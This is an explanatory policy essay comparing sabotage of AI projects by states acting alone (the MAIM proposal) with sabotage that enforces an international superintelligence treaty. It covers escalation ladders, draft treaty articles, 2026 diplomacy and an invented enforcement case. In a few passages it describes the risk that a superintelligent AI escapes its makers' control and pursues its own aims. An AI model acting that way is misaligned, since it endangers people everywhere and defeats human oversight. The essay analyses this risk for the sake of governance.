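# Sabotage to enforce an international AI agreement, compared with sabotage by states acting alone

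## What sabotage of an AI project is, and what states can decide jointly

A state sabotages an AI project when it deliberately disrupts, disables or destroys an AI project in another state. A government or a private company may run the project, and the means range from cyber operations and covert action to military strikes. The idea comes from a wider debate about superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks, and what governments would do if one of them seemed close to building it.

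Two recent proposals give sabotage different roles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that rival states will deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that alarms them, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence. The coalition could enforce the treaty by disrupting forbidden projects, among other means. Neither proposal settles whether sabotage that enforces a common rule is easier to justify, and less likely to lead to war, than sabotage that each state decides on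 for itself.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) rates the risk of war as high in a world where states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects and low in a world with an internationally agreed halt. These ratings are the judgements of two MIRI researchers who prefer the halt. They concede that a halt is hard to bring about, whereas mutual threats need little cooperation. The low rating covers the halt as a whole, so it does not show whether threatening sabotage to enforce a halt would raise or lower the risk of war.

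The question became more concrete in 2026. The heads of the leading AI companies called for slower development in September, and drones hit data centres in the Persian Gulf and Russia during wars unrelated to superintelligence.

### The range of sabotage, and why AI projects are easy to reach

Hendrycks and his co-authors arrange the possible measures as a ladder. The lowest rung is espionage, which every higher rung depends on. It is not sabotage, because it collects information and damages nothing. The next rung is covert sabotage, which makes a project fail or fall short without revealing who is responsible. They compare this to Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The higher rungs are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally wider hostilities against targets unconnected with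 AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, because the lower rungs would be enough.

Some hostile measures fall outside the ladder. A government that refuses to sell advanced chips to a rival slows the rival down without damaging anything the rival already owns. Such export controls are an alternative to sabotage and are much more common.

The level of escalation also affects who can make the decision. A council of states can vote publicly for an air strike and the strike may still succeed, but covert interference would lose much of its effect if the council debated it first.

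Large AI projects are exposed to all of this because of how companies build them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of specialised chips working together, which companies house in very large buildings that need a lot of power and cooling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that data centres are hard to defend because they are big and immobile, and hard to replace because they are expensive and slow to build. They have historically averaged about 100,000 square feet (some 9,300 square metres), and the ones that train leading models can be far larger. The original plan for the Stargate campus in the United Arab Emirates covered ten square miles.

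Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a state could protect its data centres by burying them. They estimate that building underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the project would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal insiders. MAIM depends on projects staying vulnerable, because the threat of sabotage won't deter a state that can withstand it. Barnett and Scher are more cautious. They agree that rivals can probably see and reach each other's projects today, but only because training needs so many chips, and they warn that this could change.

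The draft treaty depends on the same physical fact. Its inspectors could check compliance because the chips are of few enough kinds, and in few enough places, to count. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If a dangerous system ever needed no more hardware than that, inspectors would struggle to find it and saboteurs would struggle to hit it, which would weaken both arrangements.

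Concentration also means that an attack on an AI project can interrupt ordinary online services, because some data centres that train AI models run those services too. When Ukraine struck three sites of the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, people across Russia had trouble with email, payments and navigation.

### Why a state might fear a rival's superintelligence

Suppose first that the rival keeps control of what it builds. Nuclear deterrence works because a state that attacks a nuclear power must expect destruction in return. A superintelligent system could speed up military research so much that its owner learned to track every enemy submarine and mobile launcher, or to intercept whatever missiles survived a first strike. The other side's arsenal would then no longer protect it. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this outcome a "strategic monopoly". A state that sees it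 coming has a reason to act before it happens.

In support, the paper cites the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear weapons programme. But the example also counts against the point, because the United States held back, China tested a bomb in 1964, and the two countries lived with the result.

The rival could also lose control of its AI. AI systems already do part of the work of AI research, and a state in a hurry might let them do nearly all of it, with each generation designing the next faster than people could check. Hendrycks and colleagues think that in a full-speed attempt of this kind, the makers would very probably lose control. Control is difficult because an automated process, rather than a programmer, shapes a modern AI's behaviour. The process adjusts billions of numerical settings until the system performs well, and, as Scher and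 colleagues stress, no one can then say with certainty why the system does what it does or how it would act in unfamiliar conditions. If such a system pursued aims of its own and was more capable than the people in charge of it, it would endanger every country, including the one that built it.

Experts disagree about how likely that is. Scher and his co-authors cite a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. Analysts interviewed by ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) were also divided.

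These two fears lead governments to want different things. A state that fears only its rival's success would like the rival to stop while its own work continues, and would accept a limit on itself only to get one on its rival. A state that fears loss of control has a reason to want everyone limited, itself included, so this fear is the natural basis for a joint rule. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) builds on it. Wagman, who once chaired Israel's authority against money laundering, thinks Washington and Beijing don't need shared values to agree on avoiding catastrophe, but that restraint makes sense for either of them only if it is confident that the other is restrained too.

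Under MAIM, a mistaken fear can lead to sabotage just as a justified one can. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state should expect sabotage if "*any* rival believes it poses an unacceptable risk". It therefore matters a great deal whose belief can trigger sabotage, and at what point.

### Four decisions, each joint or separate

Talk of "joint" or "unilateral" sabotage hides the fact that several decisions come before the act and that states can share some of them while keeping others to themselves. Four matter here:

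- Setting the limit: someone decides which AI development is forbidden. The draft treaty bans training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>.
- Finding a breach: someone judges, from evidence that may be thin or secret, that a particular state or company has crossed the limit.
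- Deciding to act: someone concludes that sabotage or force is the right response to this breach, as opposed to a warning, sanctions or more inspections.
- Carrying out the act: someone supplies the hackers, agents or aircraft.

An authorisation is permission for sabotage from a body other than the state that will carry it out. A state that goes ahead without one is acting alone, and so is a small group of allies that does the same.

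The table shows how the two AI proposals fill the four places. The other rows cover an operation that the United Nations Security Council authorises under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council order sanctions or permit force, and the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

| | Setting the limit | Finding a breach | Deciding to act | Carrying out the act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Each state, by its own view of what is destabilising | Each state, mostly by spying; inspections could help | Each state | Each state; joint off-switches are a possible addition |
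| 2025 draft agreement | Jointly, by treaty | Jointly, alongside separate checks by the US and China | Under the treaty, as an enforcement measure | Member states |
| Security Council operation | Jointly, by the Council | Jointly, by the Council | Jointly, by the Council | States that volunteer |
| Iraq, 2003 | Jointly, by Council resolutions from 1991 | Jointly in 2002, but the US and its allies judged alone that Iraq had missed its last chance | The US and its allies | The US and its allies |

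Iraq is the most instructive case in the table. The Security Council had barred Iraq from having weapons of mass destruction, and in 2002 it found Iraq in breach and gave it a final opportunity to comply. The United States and Britain argued that earlier resolutions already authorized them to invade, but most Council members did not accept this. Parties to an AI treaty could likewise agree on a rule and still disagree about whether to enforce it by force.

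The Security Council row has the opposite pattern. The Council has no army, so individual states always do the fighting, but with its authorisation. Its weakness is that any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution, and the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, the United States and China, are both permanent members. The Council could in principle authorise force against a forbidden project in a third country, but it could act against a project in the United States or China only if that country's own government let the vote pass.

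Both AI proposals combine national and joint action. Hendrycks and colleagues leave the threat of sabotage to individual states, but they think inspections would make it more stable, and they mention off-switches that states would control jointly. Scher and colleagues want a common treaty, but they give special weight to independent checks by the United States and China, because neither would rely on the other's word. Their plan also shows that a treaty can list disruption among its measures and still leave room for dispute about who may order it and on what evidence. A treaty's text needs the most care on these points.

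### Where AI diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding international limit on AI development exists. The draft treaty is a proposal by researchers, who acknowledge that the political will for it is missing. The Security Council has not imposed a limit either, though it held a meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, where the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ambassadors.

In the two weeks before those briefings, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the race towards self-improving AI, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published a plan for slowing the most advanced development. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September. Wagman summarises Amodei's plan as having three levels: action inside companies,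 then among companies and governments, and finally a worldwide arrangement that includes China.

The plan has made the most progress at the first level. ABC News reported that Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown and that Sam Altman of OpenAI also scaled back development at his company. The obstacles to going further were clear from the start. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and resistance from President Donald Trump, who told reporters that month that "whoever wins with AI wins". Amodei himself warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. The episode produced promises by American companies, which those companies can withdraw.

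Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Washington meeting produced the most on AI. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They also promised faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough in any of this. Still, a government whose training run fails for no obvious reason could use the incident channel to ask questions before assuming an attack.

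In Shenzhen on 19 November the two leaders agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the understanding afterwards in these terms, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Even if it works well, it concerns the use of AI in war and places no ceiling on what either country may build. (Bessent's phrase for the technology was "super intelligence", which the Trump administration uses for AI of every kind. The word has its narrower meaning here.)

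The two leaders were far apart on limits to AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control. That week the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) described a warm meeting that left the chip dispute unresolved. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

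A deal between the United States and China would not be enough by itself. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join a coalition led by the two countries, some of them in return for security or access to AI infrastructure. They propose economic sanctions where such benefits fail to persuade a state. This coalition would require the United States and China to agree on a limit first.

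## The case for leaving sabotage to each state

The argument for leaving sabotage to each state starts from the absence of any agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in the paper they published in March 2025, ask what governments would do if one of them came close to superintelligence and no treaty restrained it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI. They reason in four steps:

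1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it.
2. States can already stop such a project, because it is large, exposed and easy to spy on.
3. Each state knows that its rivals have both the means and a motive to do this. It must therefore expect them to disable its own project before completion.
4. A state that expects its rivals to stop its bid gains nothing by making one, so no state bids.

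Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a stalemate that postpones superintelligence while other AI work continues. They want countries to go on strengthening their economies and armed forces with AI, while keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from terrorists.

A government can accept the first step whether or not it thinks superintelligence could be controlled, because it would have to worry about either domination by a rival or catastrophe. But the step leaves out the possibility that a rival controls its system and gains only a moderate advantage from it, which would give other states far less reason to risk a war. The third step depends on what governments believe about each other, because a state's ability to sabotage can't deter rivals who don't know about it.

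### Stopping a project compared with retaliating

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the usual name for nuclear deterrence between two powers. MAD relies on the threat that the victim will retaliate after an attack, which strategists call deterrence by punishment. MAIM instead relies on the threat that a rival will disable a project before it is finished, which they call deterrence by denial.

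In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) use this difference to answer critics who judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney had argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, among other things, retaliation would be unreliable and a victim might not know whom to blame. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't require anyone to retaliate, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it could never identify the saboteur. That is right as long as the state suspects sabotage, but a company that blames a failed training run on its own engineers may simply start again.

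Denial may fail to deter where punishment would succeed, because a state that loses an AI project to sabotage loses little more than the project, whereas nuclear retaliation can make an attack ruinous. If success were worth ten times what the project costs, a state that gave its rivals an 80% chance of stopping it would still gain on average by trying. It would lose on average only if that chance passed 90%. Leaders who expected lasting supremacy from superintelligence might value it far more highly than that, and then only near-certain sabotage would deter them. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

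Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state would keep racing against the response they describe, but their argument does not depend on this. Even a state that raced regardless would have to spend money on protecting its project, and it might choose less risky methods if its rivals tied their threats to the riskiest ones. So MAIM could succeed through sabotage as well as through the fear of it. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which has failed once anyone launches a missile, MAIM could involve a good deal of interference and still be working by its supporters' standard. This matters for estimating how often it would bring rivals close to war.

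### Keeping the threat predictable

Hendrycks and his co-authors write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", though people often read it as a call to attack data centres. They don't urge any government to attack, and their advice is about managing a danger that they think governments face regardless. But their account is not purely descriptive, because they also want states to get better at disabling AI projects by cyber means, so that nobody has to resort to bombs.

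Hendrycks and his co-authors take Cold War arms control as their model. The United States and the Soviet Union learned that nuclear deterrence had to be maintained, and in 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest a similar understanding that states will not fortify their data centres, so that no state has to act early for fear that a rival's project will soon be too well protected to sabotage.

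A known ladder of escalation would also reduce the risk of misreading an attack. Governments would know in advance which steps their rivals might take against a threatening project, from spying to military strikes, and in what order. A government that found an intruder in one of its data centres could then recognise the intrusion as a limited warning, when it might otherwise suspect the start of a war. Each side would also have to convince the other that it was ready to act.

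Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that companies build large data centres far from cities, as the nuclear powers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Distance gives less protection to people who rely on a data centre's services, as Russians found when Ukraine struck Yandex. To protect them, the paper would separate projects that could upset the balance of power from data centres that run everyday AI services. Inspectors would help governments tell the two apart. An AI system might do the inspecting, by examining a project's code on site and reporting only whether the project complied, which would protect commercial and military secrets. Hendrycks and his co-authors acknowledge that this last idea is speculative.

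They also want tighter controls on chip smuggling. The threat of sabotage deters governments that weigh the consequences, but it would work badly against an extremist group with a large stock of chips.

Most of these measures need a rival's cooperation. A government can threaten sabotage alone, but it can't create a shared ladder or send inspectors into another country's data centres uninvited. MAIM's proponents want this cooperation, which readers who treat MAIM as the opposite of a treaty tend to miss. They think the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja write that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty but that "more stable forms include verification and enforcement". They hope deterrence will hold off a dangerous race for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify. They therefore disagree with treaty supporters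 partly about sequence. They would let states threaten each other first and negotiate under that threat, because they doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

### The restatement of September 2025

Six months after the original paper, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, answered its critics in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine that the Center funds and Hendrycks edits. They put more weight on one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. The United States and China were probably only months apart in AI, and critics had taken this as evidence that neither could pull decisively ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country with a recursion under way could turn a short lead into an overwhelming one. They quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam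 Altman of OpenAI on AI speeding up AI research, to show that the companies are planning for it.

A recursion also combines the two dangers in the paper's first step. Even allies of the state that started it would have reason to object, because that state might lose control of the result. This makes a recursion a better target for a threat than a vague milestone such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks), which Hendrycks and Khoja reject as a trigger. The start of a recursion is still hard to identify, since a company could hand over the work gradually.

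The essay also justifies sabotage more forcefully. Rehman and colleagues had called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the coercive state is the one pursuing total dominance through superintelligence, and that its rivals are defending themselves. They add that other states can consider this pursuit an act of war. They admit that most governments don't see it that way yet, but expect attitudes to change as officials understand what superintelligence would mean.

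This claim matters a lot because governments find pre-emptive force much easier to defend than preventive force. Pre-emptive force meets an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force meets a danger that may arise later. The 2025 paper uses the term "preventive sabotage", while the later essay uses "preemption" and gives American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a parallel. A half-built AI system is not an attack in the ordinary sense, so "preemption" fits only if the attempt to build it already counts as one. That is plausible for a government that openly seeks supremacy, but less so for a company competing for customers. A state that fears only that a rival will lose control of its AI isn't accusing the rival of aggression at all.

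Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that critics blame MAIM for dangers the race itself creates. Governments would spy on each other's projects, misjudge them and feel tempted to attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. To objections about poor observation, unclear red lines and escalation, they answer that inspections and continuing talks would help and that some ambiguity can itself deter. They make a strong case that a race with these measures is better than a race without them. Some people would instead compare the race with a jointly enforced halt, and Hendrycks and Khoja mainly reply that rivals won't accept a halt until they can enforce it.

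### Stokes on a state that has fallen behind

Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, approaches sabotage from the position of a state that is losing the race. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published his *Superpowers and AGI* on 27 August 2026. His subject is AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence. He "stipulates a world where AGI is imminent or already exists", without forecasting one, and works out what Washington and Beijing would face in four phases: when both are pursuing AGI, when one is on the cusp of it, when only one has it, and when both have it.

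According to Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, Stokes writes that what he calls the "laggard state" could "sabotage the leading state's AGI systems, either through physical infiltration or offensive cyber operations". He also suggests that "Cyberattacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The rest of his reasoning is similar to the ladder of Hendrycks and his co-authors, in which less visible measures carry less risk.

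He treats air strikes as a possibility too. "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions," he writes, but he warns that strikes would be the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war. The French site Developpez.com opened its article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, with this passage. His formal recommendation in the CNAS report is more modest than the headlines. He wants the US government to run a "scenario exercise" on when and how it might intervene against a Chinese AGI project. He also recommends diplomatic channels with China on AI and preparations to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

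Stokes went a little further at an online event on 3 September. He said that American agencies, including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency, should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. He compared this to an earlier generation of officials, who had to learn the science of nuclear weapons before they could work out policy. An agency that did this work properly would have a standard of evidence before a crisis, which is better than improvising one. But the US government would set that standard alone, and China would have no say in it.

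His report also gives a reason to doubt the first step of the MAIM argument. He argues that a country that built AGI "would not automatically convert" it into geopolitical dominance, because it would have to find valuable uses for the technology and make them profitable, which might not always work. If he is right, a state that had fallen behind would have time to copy the leader or bargain with it, and much less reason to risk a strike. He also allows that AGI may arrive gradually and without anyone being able to observe it, in which case officials might not know which phase they were in.

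The idea of a laggard state is not specific to the United States. Chinese planners could apply the same reasoning to American data centres, and they would have more immediate cause to do so, since Stokes himself puts the United States some months ahead.

Chinese outlets picked up the story on 4 September, three weeks before Xi visited Washington. The news site Guancha (观察者网, 2026) headlined it *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心*, roughly "'Utterly reckless': US think tank actually proposes attacking Chinese data centres". The military channel of China.com (中华网, 2026) put "military strikes" in its headline above the same opening sentence. 华侨网 (2026), a Chinese-language site with a Canadian readership, carried a full version that drew on reporting by Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*. Its writer concedes that a think tank's report is not a US government decision, but thinks public talk of such strikes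 still poisons the atmosphere. The writer also describes the targets as civilian infrastructure and insists that technological competition is no reason to go to war. The accusation of recklessness came from an American, William Hartung of the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, who warned of a war between two nuclear powers.

The article omits Stokes's scenario exercise and his call for talks with China. A few outlets repeating one story is weak evidence of what Chinese officials think, and Trump and Xi still agreed on an AI dialogue later that month. But MAIM requires each side to understand the other's threats as limited and conditional, and these outlets presented a think tank's list of options to Chinese readers as a proposal to attack their country.

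### Acting without permission

The best reason to leave sabotage to each state is that no international body has to agree first. Hendrycks and his co-authors stress that their arrangement only needs governments to understand their position, without a long negotiation. To enforce a treaty, states must first negotiate it, then agree that someone has broken it and decide how to respond. A state acting alone can skip these steps. It can also rely on secret intelligence that it would never show to a council, and act before the other side has time to prepare.

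Leaving sabotage to each state affects deterrence as well as speed. A government that races in breach of a treaty can hope to delay the inspectors, dispute their evidence or split the members when they vote. Under MAIM those tactics would not protect it, because it would have to reassure every capable rival separately and could not be sure that any of them would wait for a debate to finish.

The advantage is greatest where the project belongs to the United States or China, because either could veto action by the Security Council. If either government concluded this month that the other was about to start an intelligence recursion, it would have no treaty to invoke. It could raise its fears through the new incident channel, but beyond that it could use only its own spies, hackers and aircraft.

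## The case for sabotage as the last resort of a treaty

Supporters of a treaty on superintelligence have to say what its members should do about a state that defies it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who leads research at MIRI, gave his answer in *TIME* in March 2023, just after an open letter had called for a six-month pause in the largest training runs. His article, listed by *TIME* as "The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough", called for an indefinite worldwide halt to such runs, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would track every AI chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of chips, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thought they should fear a war between nations less than a breach of the halt.

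Some readers thought Yudkowsky was proposing nuclear strikes. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he answers that a conventional missile would be enough, that it would be used only after diplomacy had failed, and that he wants to keep the taboo on the first use of nuclear weapons. His example is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored data centre, he would have diplomats warn it that the United States and China were terrified and that they would destroy the site if it didn't shut it down. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with a nuclear weapon, because its leaders know how that would end for them, but he would support the strike despite the risk. Taking that risk makes sense only to someone who thinks the data centre might kill everyone, and the warning would work only if North Korea believed that the United States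 and China thought so too.

Yudkowsky defends the threat of force by comparing it with tax law. The state ultimately backs its tax demands with force, but citizens know the rules, pay, and never face it. People reasonably fear such force less than violence they can't foresee. He wants the force behind an AI ban to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", and to come from a short list of sources whose rules anyone can learn.

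He rejects private violence for the same reason. The subject had become pressing after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. An attack on one company or researcher would hardly delay AI, because competitors would buy the chips and someone else would make the discovery a few months later. A superintelligence built in Iceland would endanger people everywhere, so he thinks only a rule that holds in every country can help.

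One reader who replied to the essay accepted the case for predictable punishment but doubted that predictability depends on the state, since governments often make exceptions to their own rules. A treaty has to meet that objection, because a government that bombs a data centre on its own reading of secret evidence may be as hard to predict as a saboteur under MAIM, even if it cites the treaty. Predictability therefore depends largely on the procedure for deciding on a strike, which Yudkowsky's article left open and his colleagues at MIRI have since drafted.

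### The limit and the council that controls it

Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025 as an illustration for governments to revise, and they call many of its numbers best guesses. Their case for using force to uphold the treaty rests on a comparison with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). The NPT probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it and built bombs, and North Korea left it and built them too. The world has lived with those exceptions. Scher and colleagues think an AI treaty would fail with even one exception, because one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, and they argue that even a 10% chance of this would justify a halt. Someone who puts the chance far lower will find the rest of their enforcement plan hard to accept.

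The ceiling on training, 10<sup>24</sup> operations, is lower than what the leading developers already use. By mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded it. The figure is cautious because nobody knows at what scale a system becomes dangerous. It is also meant to leave a margin for better algorithms, which have been cutting the computing needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. A lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> applies to further training of models that predate the agreement. For a run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, the developer must let inspectors examine its code and data and may use only approved techniques. Inspectors from both the United States and China must be at the site and approve the run in writing before it starts.

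The allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s is based on these figures. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>. Members would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it to a declared site that inspectors can visit, and register it with the coalition.

Gathering the chips in a few large sites also helps enforcement, because a rival can watch and disable them more easily. Scher and colleagues expect this to strengthen deterrence by denial, which is also how MAIM is meant to work. Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, they don't ask companies to build far from cities. They think states could usually shut down an offending data centre without much harm to anyone nearby.

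An Executive Council governs the agreement. Its first members are the United States and China, which can admit others, and it acts only by consensus. Each member can also veto decisions of the technical body that runs inspections. In an emergency the head of that body can change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. So neither the United States nor China can loosen or tighten the limit for long without the other's agreement. Other countries may propose amendments and attend reviews, but they have no vote. For them the limit would be joint only in that they had chosen to join an agreement whose rules two other governments control.

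### From a suspicion to an inspection

Under Article XI of the draft, any member may raise a concern about another. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. This procedure is adapted from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an explanation. The shorter deadline is meant to be quick enough that states will wait for a ruling before they act. If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser may take it to the council and ask for an inspection.

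Article X covers these challenge inspections, which require credible information. That information could come from a member's own intelligence service or from an insider, since the draft promises whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. Both the United States and China must agree to the inspection. The state concerned then has 24 hours to open the site. Meanwhile, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors. No country has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

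Under the consensus rule, either of the two leading powers could block an inspection of a suspicious site on its own territory. It could not use the rule to keep inspectors out of its declared data centres, because continuous monitoring there needs no vote. For undeclared sites, Scher and colleagues rely on the two governments' own checks, and they require the technical body to give both governments everything it learns, unfiltered.

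If the council finds a violation, it can impose closer monitoring, order the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions. A version of this provision on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also lets the council take its recommendations to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. *Article XI Dispute Resolution* follows the Chemical Weapons Convention here too.

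### What Article XII permits

Protective Actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware or the facilities that support it. A member may take them when it has credible evidence that a state or anyone else is working towards superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council normally come first. The draft bases this power on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, a reading that many international lawyers would contest.

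The wording gives the decision to "a State Party", meaning any member. The council may recommend action, but members don't have to wait for its recommendation. Article XII requires credible evidence, but the council doesn't have to find a breach first. The draft therefore gives every member a standing permission to judge for itself, which is looser than an authorisation for one particular operation.

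A definition near the start of the draft makes the test easier to meet. A developer who trains an AI beyond the agreed limits without approval "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A state that wants to act can therefore rely on a count of operations instead of proving what a rival intended, which is usually the hardest thing to show. The assumption makes the rule clear, but it also means a state could use force against a project no more powerful than dozens of models that companies built before the agreement. The government under attack would surely say this was disproportionate.

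The permission also covers forbidden research, because the draft bans work on better training methods and more efficient chips. A small group of researchers leaves far less evidence than a building full of hardware, so an accusation of forbidden research would be harder to check and more likely to be wrong.

After a state acts, it must publish a statement that explains the action's purpose, names the assets it targeted, and lists the conditions under which the state promises to stop. The state may delay the statement only as long as security requires. The action ends when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped, when someone verifies that the chips have been surrendered or destroyed, or when the acting state decides that the threat is over. Other members promise not to treat a measured Protective Action as a provocation and not to retaliate. The council then reviews every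 action.

A government can't escape this by leaving the agreement. Under Article XV it must give twelve months' notice and spend that year handing over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, or disabling them under supervision. After it leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions if there is credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have in mind North Korea, which continued its nuclear programme after leaving the NPT despite UN sanctions. They cite those sanctions as a precedent for acting against a state that has withdrawn, but the Security Council imposed them collectively, and they involved no attack. Countries that wanted a stronger barrier to withdrawal could fit their data centres with switches that let each side shut down the other's chips.

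### An invented case

Suppose that the agreement is in force and that Arland, an ordinary member, has hidden 400 H100s in a warehouse, at a cost of about $12.5 million in 2025 prices. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a training run on these chips would pass 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about seven hours and 10<sup>24</sup> in about 29 days. Ten days into the run, one of the engineers flees with the project's records to Belland, a member without a seat on the council. Satellites would probably have missed the site, since clusters of around a thousand chips or fewer may be hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues.

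| Day | Event | Article | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Belland sends its concern to Arland, the council and the head of the technical body | XI | Belland |
| 1 | Arland acknowledges it, within the 36 hours allowed | XI | Arland |
| 5 | Arland explains that the chips are for weather forecasting | XI | Arland |
| 7 | The council orders a challenge inspection at Belland's request | X | US and China together |
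| 8 | The 24 hours run out and Arland has not opened the warehouse | X | Arland |
| 9 | The council finds a violation, calls for sanctions and recommends Protective Actions | XI | US and China together |
| 15 | Sanctions have had no effect; Belland disables the cluster by a cyber operation and publishes its statement | XII | Belland |
| 20 | Arland gives up the chips, inspectors confirm it, and Belland ends its operation | XII | The coalition |
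| 40 | The council reviews what Belland did | XII | US and China together |

Belland acts four days before the run would have passed 10<sup>24</sup>. But Arland had been in breach from the start because it kept a cluster outside the declared sites and passed 10<sup>22</sup> without approval. Under the draft, Arland would therefore be presumed to be pursuing superintelligence, even if its engineers only wanted a better translation system.

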